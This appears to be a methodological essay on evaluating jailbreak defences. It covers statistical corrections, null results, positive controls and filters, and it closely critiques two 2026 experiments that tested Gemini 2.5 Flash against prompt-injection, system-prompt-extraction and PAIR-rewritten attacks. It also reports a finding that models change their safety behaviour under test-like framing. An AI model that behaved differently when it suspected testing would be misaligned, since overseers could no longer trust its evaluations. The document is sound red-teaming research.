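Experimenters often test each attack category separately. If training made no difference in any category, ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 30 tests would have a 79% chance. Pratap and colleagues made 30 comparisons between defended and undefended models and said they had not corrected for multiple comparisons, so a single striking result among them deserves little weight. Repeating an experiment and reporting the best run creates the same problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled their three runs into one test because choosing the smallest of three p-values would have nearly tripled the false-positive rate.

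There are three common corrections, which can give quite different answers. Take five categories with p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300:

- Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and accepts only p-values up to 0.01. One category passes.
- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Two categories pass. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni's method and never finds less, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's.
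- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the categories that pass, instead of the chance of having any. Four categories pass.

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for categories to investigate further, while Holm's method is better for claiming that training works in a particular category. Both methods raise the number of prompts needed. With ten categories and a baseline that refuses nothing, the smallest p-value must be 0.005 or less to pass Holm's first step, which takes nine blocked prompts in a single category instead of the six needed without correction.

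Correcting for multiple comparisons protects against false claims that training helps. It also makes false claims that training adds nothing more likely, because fewer real effects reach significance. To claim that training's contribution is below the margin in every category, the experimenter has to show this separately for each category, with enough prompts in each. These tests need no correction, because the overall claim fails if any one of them fails.

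Most experiments are too small to test each category separately. Alseelawi and Aljumaily address this by testing their main hypotheses on all items of a given type together and treating results for single subject areas as descriptive. Similarly, an experimenter with 160 prompts in ten categories could run one test on all the prompts and report each category's block rates with confidence intervals. If a category had 16 independent prompts and none were blocked, the upper limit for its block rate would be 19%.

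## What a null result implies about coverage

Suppose an experimenter sends the same jailbreak prompts to a model with safety training and its counterpart without it, and finds no difference in block rates. This could mean that safety training covers none of these attacks, or that it blocked many of them and the experiment failed to record it.

Medical statisticians have long warned against this mistake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a sample size calculation had called for 1,800. It had only a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter to patients. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the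 data were consistent with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Such mistakes can do harm. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, yet the trials together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. According to Altman and Bland, doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of the main drug because so many results were non-significant.

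Those trials had too few patients. A jailbreak experiment can miss an effect for several other reasons, and adding more prompts won't fix most of them.

### Six premises

To get from "the experiment detected no difference" to "safety training covers none of the attacks we care about", the experimenter has to assume that:

1. The prompts reached the model.
2. They asked for something the model should refuse.
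3. The scoring would have registered a refusal.
4. The baseline was a fair comparison.
5. The sample was large enough to exclude a contribution that matters.
6. The attack suite represents the attacks of concern.

If any of these is false, the null may have an explanation other than useless training.

A rate limit, a server fault or a filter left on by mistake can stop prompts before they reach the model. If the scoring counts every error message as a non-refusal, both conditions will have a block rate of 0%. Maiorano had to repeat one run because all 1,430 results were errors. An experimenter can detect this failure by mixing in harmless questions with known answers, which the model can answer only if it receives them.

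Some prompts, like some of the political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, may not deserve a refusal. An attack meant to run up an operator's bill with very long replies may also contain nothing that safety training teaches a model to refuse. Reviewers can find such prompts by checking each prompt against the developer's policy before seeing any replies.

A scoring rule that misses refusals can produce a null result no matter how well the training works. Reading a few replies will usually reveal the problem. If a fifth of the replies scored as answers were really refusals or safe partial answers, a random sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one.

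A base model that is too incompetent to give harmful help can hide the effect of safety training. The experimenter can test its competence with harmless questions of similar difficulty. But an incompetent base model can explain a null result only if the trained model blocks something, because training's contribution can't be above zero if the trained model's true block rate is zero.

Chance can also hide an effect. The experimenter should check whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below the smallest contribution that matters, as in an equivalence test.

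Even if safety training has no effect on the prompts in a test suite, it may block other attacks. Kaur points out that results on test prompts don't limit what could happen in real use unless we assume some link between the two. In principle, a model could answer every prompt in the suite and refuse every attack outside it. A null result is almost inevitable if the suite contains only prompts that had already jailbroken the trained model.

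Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Since the queries came from ordinary use, this doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow that comparison, but an operator can compare the suite with attacks in its own logs.

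### Assay sensitivity and positive controls

The FDA's 2001 version of ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups in clinical trials, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. When a drug does no better than a placebo in a trial, either the drug doesn't work or the trial wasn't capable of showing that it does.

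The guideline lists faults in drug trials that can hide a real effect, and several have counterparts in jailbreak experiments. Patients who don't take the drug are like prompts that never reach the model. Patients who don't have the disease are like harmless prompts, and patients who would have recovered anyway are like attacks that fail even against a model without safety training.

These faults make a null result more likely, so researchers who hope to find a difference have a strong incentive to avoid them. The FDA guideline notes that this incentive can be much weaker when researchers want to show no difference.

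Unlike a positive result, a null result doesn't show that a trial could detect a difference between a drug and a placebo. Researchers can get that evidence by adding a third group of patients who receive a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the trial could detect an effect and the new drug is probably less effective than the known one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new drug.

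Positive controls in a jailbreak experiment serve the same purpose as a known drug in a drug trial. They are most useful if the untrained model has answered them in earlier runs. If the experiment records refusals by the trained model and answers by the untrained model, the prompts are reaching both models, the scoring recognises at least some refusals, and the untrained model can give harmful help.

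Easy controls show only that the experiment can detect obvious blocks. Studies of whether a drug disturbs the heart's electrical rhythm face a similar problem, because researchers hope for a null result. ICH's *E14 Questions and Answers* (2012) calls for evidence of assay sensitivity, meaning that the study could have detected an effect, before such a null is accepted. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) recommends that developers of automated methods for reading heart traces show that the methods can detect effects close to the threshold of regulatory concern. The equivalent for a jailbreak experiment would be controls that include safe partial answers and attacks that the model refuses only some of the time.

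Controls also help to show how much a null is worth. Kaur judges a null by how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another, and argues that without a positive control it can't be weighed at all. Kaur is concerned with tests that find no harmful replies, but the same reasoning applies to tests that find no blocks. Suppose training blocks 10% of a population of attacks, the baseline blocks none and the scoring rule never reports a false block. Then

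probability of recording no blocks = (1 − 0.1 × s)^n

where n is the number of independent prompts and s is the share of true blocks that the rule detects. With 45 prompts and a perfect rule, the probability is under 1%. A null would then favour "training blocks nothing" over "training blocks 10%" by about 115 to 1. If the rule detects only a tenth of true blocks, the probability is 64% and the null favours "nothing" by just 1.6 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The experimenter can estimate s from the controls, provided the model words its refusals of the controls much as it words its refusals of the attacks.

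Passing controls can't make up for a small sample. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio, reports an analysis with a clean null result and passing controls. A power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

The same researchers used another check that would suit jailbreak experiments. They removed interference from their recordings, which made a known effect easier to detect but didn't increase the effect they were looking for. An experimenter who has saved the models' replies can similarly rescore them with a better judge. If the new judge detects more refusals among the controls but still no blocks among the attacks, the null result becomes more convincing. If it detects that the trained model blocked many of the attacks, the original null was probably a scoring failure.

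### Nulls with and without a filter

A null behind a filter has a further possible explanation, which is that training and the filter block the same prompts. Suppose a filter blocks 10 of 100 attack prompts, and the filter with a safety-trained model behind it also blocks 10. To keep things simple, suppose the untrained model refuses nothing. Training has added nothing to the filter, but we don't know what the trained model would have done with the 10 prompts it never received:

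| What the trained model would refuse | Filter alone | Filter and training | Training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10 prompts | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Four of those 10 | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 0% |

In all three cases, both defences miss the other 90 attacks. Training might block all 10 of the prompts that the filter blocks, or none of them, and only testing without the filter can show which. This test requires resending only those 10 prompts, because the other 90 have already reached the model.

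If the safety-trained model refuses the same 10 prompts that the filter blocks, the operator could remove the filter without letting through any more of these attacks. Training would also provide a backup if an attacker reworded one of the 10 to get past the filter. If the model refuses none of them, the filter is the system's only protection against these attacks.

The null result limits how much training could block without the filter. If the scoring works, training blocked none of the 90 prompts that passed the filter, so training alone could block at most the other 10, or 10% of this suite. If the filter had blocked 90 of the 100 prompts, a null result would have left open the possibility that training alone blocks anywhere from none to 90%. A null result is therefore much more informative about training when the filter blocks little.

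Drug researchers face a similar problem when they add a new drug to a standard one. According to the FDA guideline, this design is useful only if the standard treatment isn't fully effective, and it usually succeeds only if the two drugs work in different ways.

Without a filter, every prompt reaches the model, so overlap with the filter can't explain a null result. Either training has little or no effect on these attacks or the experiment is flawed. A null result without a filter is stronger evidence that training has little or no effect than one with a filter, but only if the prompts, scoring and baseline are sound. Maiorano's two 2026 experiments produced one null result with a filter and one without.

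### When a null is useful to a defender

Someone running a system can reasonably find a null result useful even when its cause is unclear, if they treat it as an upper limit on how much training contributes for a named attack suite, model and scoring rule. Maiorano, for example, calls a 0% block rate on prompts written to evade the filter "meaningful".

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a quick way to estimate such a limit. If a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The Wilson limit is slightly higher because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side instead of 5%. The experimenter still has to correct the limit for any blocks that the scoring misses.

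If nobody has checked a scoring rule based on stock refusal phrases, the limit applies only to replies containing those phrases. That limit could still help an operator whose monitoring counts the same phrases, because the monitoring would record almost no refusals by this model, whatever the model was doing. The operator couldn't use it to estimate how much harmful help the model gives.

The strength of evidence needed depends on the decision. A misleading null might lead an operator to add another defence, which wastes some money, or to switch to a model without safety training, which could expose the system to many more attacks. Altman and Bland raised a similar concern about public health, questioning whether an absence of evidence was a good enough reason to do nothing.

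Under Kaur's rule for weighing two kinds of error, the evidence should favour the riskier choice by at least 100 to 1 if both hypotheses seem equally likely at first and one error is 100 times as bad as the other. An operator with a perfect scoring rule would need 44 independent prompts with no recorded blocks to reach that level against the possibility that training blocks 10% of attacks. With a scoring rule that detects only a tenth of true blocks, the operator would need about 460.

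### What a positive result permits

A positive result needs less support than a null result. If the trained model always refuses an attack prompt and the untrained model always answers it, that prompt alone disproves the claim that training covers none of the suite. The result also shows that the experiment can detect a block.

A result from one test condition doesn't show how much training adds in others. A difference measured without a filter may disappear behind one if the filter blocks the same prompts. A difference measured behind a filter shows that training blocks some attacks the filter misses, but a better filter might catch them. The size of the difference may also be wrong if the baseline is a placeholder or the judge makes different errors on the two models.

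Models may also respond differently when a prompt looks like part of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that test-like framing changed the safety behaviour of open models, though the effects depended on the type of cue and on the judge. A block rate measured with obvious test prompts may therefore differ from the rate in ordinary use. The paper recommends sending each request in both a test-like and an ordinary form, and including identical prompts to measure how much results vary for reasons unrelated to framing.

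Alternatively, the model may have learned to refuse particular wording. Kaur distinguishes this from a general tendency to avoid the harm however someone asks for it, and recommends reporting results on types of attack held out from the main test. If training blocks far fewer of these attacks, the positive result probably depends on familiar wording and may not last once attackers rephrase their prompts.

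Every row of the table below except the first assumes that the prompts, scoring and baseline have passed the checks above. "Margin" means the smallest contribution that matters.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No difference, and positive controls are missing or fail | None about training | Fix the setup or scoring and repeat the test |
| No difference, but the interval extends above the margin | The experiment was too small to decide | Add independent prompts |
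| No difference behind a filter, with the interval below the margin | Training adds too little to matter behind this filter, against attacks like these | Send the filtered prompts directly to both models |
| No difference without a filter, with the interval below the margin | Training alone adds too little to matter against attacks like these | Test other types of attack |
| Higher block rate with training, no filter | Training blocks some of these attacks | Repeat the test behind the operator's filter |
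| Higher block rate with training, behind a filter | Training blocks some attacks that this filter misses | Try a better filter and unfamiliar attacks |

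## The 2026 experiments that found no added blocking

In June 2026, Maiorano put a safety-trained model behind a pattern filter and recorded the same block rates as with the filter alone. In July, Maiorano removed the filter and recorded no blocks. Taken at face value, these results show that safety training contributed no blocking in either experiment. However, the model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which other researchers have found hard to jailbreak, so the results need scrutiny.

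### A real model behind the filter

The June study asked which defence stops which kind of attack. Maiorano took five categories from a list of risks kept by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security:

- jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions meant to override the operator's)
- disclosure of sensitive information
- excessive agency, where a system misuses the tools it controls
- leakage of the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions
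- unbounded consumption, which runs up the operator's costs

Maiorano wrote 60 prompts across these categories, had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase each one five times, and sent all 300 paraphrases to five versions of a chat service. Four versions had a stub in place of a model, and the fifth had Gemini.

| Condition | What answers | Pattern filter | Other controls | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
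|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Stub | Off | None | 0% | 0% |
| L1 | Stub | On | None | 10% | 2% |
| L2 | Stub | Off | Usage limits | 0% | 0% |
| L3 | Stub | On | Usage limits, protection for tools and credentials | 10% | 2% |
| L4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | Same as L3 | 10% | 2% |

The filter stopped six of the 60 original prompts: four of the 20 jailbreak prompts and two of the eight that sought the system prompt. On a set of 17 prompts in the same study, it had eliminated every successful attack in those two categories.

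Only five of the 300 paraphrases were blocked. Maiorano gives p = 0.004 for the fall in the block rate from 10% to 2%, but this treats the paraphrases as new prompts. Only six of the original prompts were blocked, so a paired test that counts each original once can't give a p-value below 0.031, or below 0.125 for jailbreaks alone. Paraphrasing does reduce blocking, though, because pattern filters miss rewordings.

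L4 matched L1 in every category, for both original and paraphrased prompts. Maiorano recorded no refusals from Gemini on the 54 original prompts that got past the filter.

Maiorano wrote that the filter and the training "produce equivalent refusal behavior" on these prompts. The results don't show this, because Gemini never received the six prompts that the filter stopped and might have answered all of them. Elsewhere in the June paper, Maiorano claims only that training added nothing measurable behind this filter, says this doesn't mean training is weak on its own, and notes that the experiment didn't test Gemini with the filter off.

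### The filter removed

Maiorano ran that condition for the July paper. L5 is L4 with the pattern filter disabled and everything else the same, including the usage limits and the temperature of 0.7. The attack suite was new, with 45 prompts in three groups:

- seven carried over from the June study's set of 17
- 25 written to evade the filter through encodings, altered spelling, unusual structure or indirect requests
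- 13 that express a harmful aim in ordinary language, with no disguise

Maiorano checked each of the 38 new prompts against all nine patterns and revised any that matched. Gemini again wrote five paraphrases of each prompt, and Maiorano ran the whole set five times. That should make 1,350 replies, but the paper reports 1,430. A phrase-matching rule detected no refusals in any of the five categories or three groups.

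In a second test, Maiorano rewrote the 25 filter-evading prompts with PAIR, the attack in which one language model revises prompts aimed at another. Block rates, this time scored by a language model, ranged from 56% to 100% depending on the category.

Maiorano concludes that training's contribution is "metric-dependent". Gemini adds no blocking when scored by the phrase rule, so an operator who monitors for fixed refusal phrases shouldn't assume that the model will stop what gets past the filter. When scored by the judge, Gemini does respond to prompts with explicit jailbreak framing, but in words that the phrase rule misses. Maiorano recommends using both kinds of scoring in future tests.

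The July paper also lists many of its limits. It covers one model at one temperature, and the prompts aren't a random sample of real attacks. Gemini wrote the paraphrases and the PAIR rewrites, answered them, and judged some of the answers. Maiorano discloses working for Lumytics, the company that runs the testing platform.

Maiorano calls the block rates lower bounds, because the phrase rule misses refusals, and also upper bounds, because an attacker who adapted to Gemini's replies would succeed more often than one using prompts written in advance. Each argument is reasonable alone, but together they mean that the measured rate could be too low or too high, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

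### A refusal rule fitted to a stub

The history of the scoring rule explains much of the result. In an early version of the June study, Maiorano counted any reply containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal. But the L3 stub gave a polite stock reply to every prompt that passed the filter, and that reply contained "I'm sorry", so harmless replies were counted as blocks. Maiorano noticed, and switched to the phrase "cannot help with that", which appears in the filter's stock message and not in the stub's ordinary reply. (Two error codes, for forbidden requests and for too many requests, also counted as blocks.)

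This fix was sound for the stubs, whose replies were set in advance, but it doesn't suit a real model, which won't necessarily refuse in the filter's words. The rule would have counted "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help you with that" as answers. In L4, it could recognise every block by the filter, but it could recognise a refusal by Gemini only if the wording was the same. L4 would therefore have matched L1 whether Gemini had answered all 54 prompts that reached it or refused all 54 in other words.

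One detail in the June paper slightly supports the second possibility. An earlier run on 25 of the prompts had suggested that Gemini blocked more than the filter did, and Maiorano attributed this to sampling noise once the full run showed no difference. But if those 25 were among the 60, any extra refusals should have appeared again in the full run unless Gemini answered differently the second time or the scoring had changed. Noise is possible, because Gemini's replies vary at a temperature of 0.7. The change of phrase is at least as good an explanation, provided it came between the two runs.

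The July study's rule needed an exact match, and its list of phrases follows, in Maiorano's words, "the prior convention" of the June study. This suggests that the list contains only "cannot help with that", but Maiorano refers to refusal markers in the plural, so the list may be longer. Readers can check it in the scripts and run files released with the paper.

*SpecEval* (2025) suggests that such a rule could miss many refusals. It includes three models' replies to a request for a phishing message. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't assist, Claude 3.7 that it "cannot and will not help", and an earlier Gemini model that the request was dangerous and that it was "programmed to be harmless and helpful". All three plainly refused, but none of those openings contains the June phrase.

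Researchers who rely on phrase matching usually check for more phrases. The list in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) has 50 entries, including "I apologize", "I will not" and "but I cannot". Matching against a list that long can also count helpful answers as refusals, since it includes "illegal" and "creativity", which appear in many helpful answers. No list can catch refusals that contain no refusing phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* treats these as a separate category, in which the reader has to infer from the reply that the model isn't going to do the task.

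### What is known about the same model

If Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 1,430 prompts, that would be hard to reconcile with other findings. *Automating Deception* (2025) tested the same model with jailbreaks spread over several turns. With the earlier turns included, attacks succeeded 0.20% of the time for requests about illegal acts and never for offensive content. The prompts and scoring were different, so the comparison is loose, but a model that resisted nearly all of those jailbreaks is unlikely to have answered every prompt in another set.

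Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that models refuse direct requests but comply when the same requests are wrapped in jailbreak text. They trained models to reply to the wrapped request as they had replied to the plain one, which made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks. The method can work only if the model already refuses many of the plain requests, because those replies are its only source of refusals.

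Their result is also hard to reconcile with Maiorano's explanation of the July figures. Maiorano suggests that training contributes only when a prompt carries explicit jailbreak framing, and that its effect is least visible on harmful requests in ordinary language. Irpan and colleagues describe the reverse. A model could show both patterns, for instance if it refused famous jailbreak wording on sight, but confirming that would take better evidence than results scored under two incompatible rules.

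However, Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it trained this generation of models to refuse fewer harmless requests, because the previous one had refused too many. Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore have answered some of Maiorano's milder prompts, and those answers may have been appropriate.

Google's service also has its own filter. In several of the tests in *Automating Deception*, it returned a "blocked by safety" status before the model had written anything. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that filters of this kind stopped 2% of requests across 16 models from several companies. So L5 may still have had an input filter, even without Maiorano's. The July paper's verdicts have no category for such a block. A reply counts as a successful attack only if it contains some text, and the verdicts for blocks cover refusal phrases, rate limits and length caps.

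### Controls and prompts

Neither paper reports a positive control on Gemini, such as a blatantly harmful request that the model had refused in earlier runs. In June, the filter's blocks at least showed that the scoring could recognise the stock message. In July, the filter was off, and the scoring recorded no blocks in the main test.

Maiorano checked the July setup by sending the seven older prompts and their paraphrases to the echoing stub, which produced no blocks in 210 replies. This rules out false blocks but not missed ones, because a scoring rule that never recognised a block would also pass.

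The 13 undisguised prompts were the closest thing to a positive control, because Maiorano expected them to show the effect of safety training most clearly. They also scored 0%, so a flaw in the scoring is the first thing to suspect.

Gemini had little reason to refuse some of the 45 prompts, only 27 of which are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A request designed to produce an expensive reply may be harmless in content, and Maiorano notes that training rarely addresses such attacks. Attacks on tools work only if there is a tool to misuse, and the service protected its tools with a separate check. In the June set, the prompts about sensitive information included requests to repeat a made-up key or made-up personal details. A model that complies with these hasn't necessarily failed at anything its developers trained it to do.

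The July suite also could not fully test whether the filter had been hiding the effect of training, which was Maiorano's question. That test needs prompts that the filter blocks, but 38 of the 45 match none of its patterns, so Gemini would have received them unchanged with the filter on. Only the seven older prompts, and any paraphrases that matched a pattern, could reveal a hidden effect. Maiorano writes that the null result rules out training being "effective but masked by the regex". At most seven original prompts test that claim, and all seven went through the same scoring rule. Sending Gemini the six prompts that the filter stopped in June would have been a more direct test.

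The comparison between groups of prompts has a different weakness. Maiorano first treats a difference in either direction as informative. More blocking of disguised prompts would suggest that the model reacts to odd surface features, and more blocking of plain prompts would suggest that it reacts to meaning. But when reporting the results, Maiorano gives the prediction as more blocking of plain prompts. A prediction that can point either way is hard to disprove, and these results can't test it because both groups had a blocking rate of 0%.

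### Recounting the prompts

The July paper calculates its 95% Wilson intervals as if every reply were independent. For unbounded consumption, three prompts and five paraphrases of each, all run five times, gave 90 replies and a published upper limit of 4%. Counting each original prompt only once raises the limit to 56%. This is the safer method because it doesn't assume that replies to a prompt and its paraphrases are independent.

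| Category | Original prompts | Published upper limit | Upper limit counting each prompt once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 27 | 0% | 12% |
| Sensitive information | 4 | 3% | 49% |
| Excessive agency | 4 | 3% | 49% |
| System prompt leakage | 7 | 2% | 35% |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 4% | 56% |

(The three middle counts are inferred from the widths of other intervals in the paper. Maiorano's text gives six prompts for system prompt leakage, but seven fits both the interval and the total of 45.)

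The limit is 7.9% for all 45 prompts together. Maiorano says the data exclude a contribution above 5 points in every category, but by this count they don't exclude one in any category or overall. The true limits probably lie between the two columns, because paraphrases add some information, but nobody has estimated how much.

The same assumption affected the planning. Maiorano expected about nine prompts per category to give an interval of plus or minus 15 points around a block rate of 50%, but nine independent prompts give plus or minus 27. Plus or minus 15 takes about 40 prompts, close to the 45 there would be if each of the five runs of the nine prompts counted as a separate prompt.

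The June null result also doesn't rule out a small effect. Gemini added no recorded blocks on 60 prompts, which puts the upper limit on its added contribution at 6.0 percentage points.

These figures bound only the share of replies that contain the scoring phrase. If Gemini never uses the phrase, another thousand replies would narrow the interval without making the result more informative.

Maiorano's statement that "H1 is refuted" is therefore too strong. H1 was the hypothesis that training raises the block rate in at least one category. The test gave p = 1.00, which means only that the two sets of recorded results didn't differ. To refute H1, the study would have needed an upper limit on the increase that was below a margin fixed in advance, and a scoring rule known to recognise Gemini's refusals, but it had neither.

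### The judged rewrites

Maiorano presents the gap between the phrase rule and the model judge as the July paper's central finding. The published percentages and intervals imply these counts:

| Category | Prompts rewritten | Verdicts | Judged as blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 16 | 80 | 45 (56%) |
| Sensitive information | 2 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Excessive agency | 2 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
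| System prompt leakage | 4 | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Unbounded consumption | 1 | 5 | 5 (100%) |

Of the judge's 125 verdicts, 83 (66%) were blocks. With five verdicts per prompt, the blocks must come from at least 17 of the 25 prompts, so chance can't explain the difference from zero. Results for individual categories are less certain. The 100% for unbounded consumption comes from a single prompt, and counting that prompt once instead of five times widens the published interval from 57–100% to 21–100%.

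What the difference means is much less clear, because Maiorano changed the prompts and the scoring at the same time:

| | Phrase rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts and paraphrases | 0% | Not reported |
| PAIR rewrites | Not reported | 66% |

The rewriting may have made Gemini refuse more often, or Gemini may have refused just as many of the original prompts and the phrase rule missed every refusal. Either could account for all 66 points. Maiorano favours a mixture, in which jailbreak framing triggers refusals that the phrase rule then misses, but the two figures needed to support this are missing. The published p-values can't separate the two causes either, because they compare the phrase rule on one set of prompts with the judge on another.

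At least 15 of the 25 rewritten prompts used encodings, altered spelling, injected formatting or unusual structure in their original form. This is a problem for the framing explanation, which assumes that the originals state their harmful aims without jailbreak framing. The 13 undisguised prompts fit that assumption, but they weren't rewritten.

The judge may also have counted replies other than refusals as blocks. PAIR's judge scores whether an attack has reached its goal, so a useless or harmless reply can count as a failed attack. That would fit the odd finding that judged block rates were highest in the categories with the least for a model to refuse. Such a judge would also score the stub's echoes as blocks, which would put the no-defence block rate near 100% and leave almost no room for training to raise it. Maiorano compares the judged rates with the phrase rule's 0% and reports no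 judged rate for the stub.

It is also unclear whose replies the judge read. Maiorano labels the verdicts as scores of Gemini's replies. But PAIR needs a target that answers while it revises a prompt, and Maiorano used the echoing stub for this. The released files of rewrites include a judge's verdict from that stage. The 125 verdicts could come from five rounds of rewriting for each of 25 prompts, or from one finished rewrite per prompt tested in five runs. Maiorano's total of about 395 distinct prompts fits the first reading, since 45 originals, 225 paraphrases and 125 rewrites add up to 395. If the verdicts did come from the rewriting stage, the judge was scoring the stub's repetitions of its input, and the study has no judged results for Gemini.

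Using the stub as PAIR's target makes the rewrites weaker attacks. Maiorano left the 13 undisguised prompts out of PAIR because the stub accepts everything, so PAIR would get no useful feedback and would only paraphrase them. The same problem applies to the other 25 prompts.

### What the stored replies could settle

Much of this can be checked because the experiments were unusually well documented. L4 and L5 differ in one setting. Maiorano fixed the July prompts in advance and released them along with the rewrites and the results, including the failed first run, labelled as unusable. The June paper discloses two scoring bugs, one of which had produced block rates of 98% to 100% for the usage limits because the test sent requests too fast. When the June results couldn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the training, Maiorano said so and ran the missing condition within weeks.

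The quickest next step is to read one reply to each of the 45 original July prompts, which would take an afternoon. If many are refusals, the scoring caused the null result, and the proportion of refusals gives a first estimate of how much Gemini actually blocked. If all 45 are full answers to requests that Google's policy forbids, the null result reflects Gemini's behavior and is striking. If they are answers to requests that no policy forbids, the problem is the attack suite.

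Scoring every stored reply with both rules would then fill in the two missing figures. Using a model judge from another company would avoid having Gemini assess itself, and two people should label a sample to check the judge. Part of this work may already be done, because Maiorano had a model judge annotate the main results without letting it change any verdict. The July paper doesn't report how often the judge and the phrase rule agreed, and leaves that for later. One possible obstacle is that the run files appear to store snippets of the replies. A snippet usually shows whether the model refused, but doesn't always show whether a reply that starts cautiously goes on to give harmful help.

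The June replies should get the same treatment. The 54 original prompts that passed the filter are the only ones in either study that show how Gemini responded behind a filter that blocked anything. Each refusal among them would add to the filter's six blocks. If Gemini refused seven or more, it stopped more of the 60 prompts than the filter did.

Even with a perfect judge, rescoring would measure only how much Gemini blocks with safety training, which is the most that training could have contributed. It can't show how much Gemini would block without the training. Repeating the July test on an open model, with and without its safety training, would measure the training's contribution. Maiorano plans to add open models from the Llama and Mistral families, and the released prompts would work unchanged on both versions of such a model.
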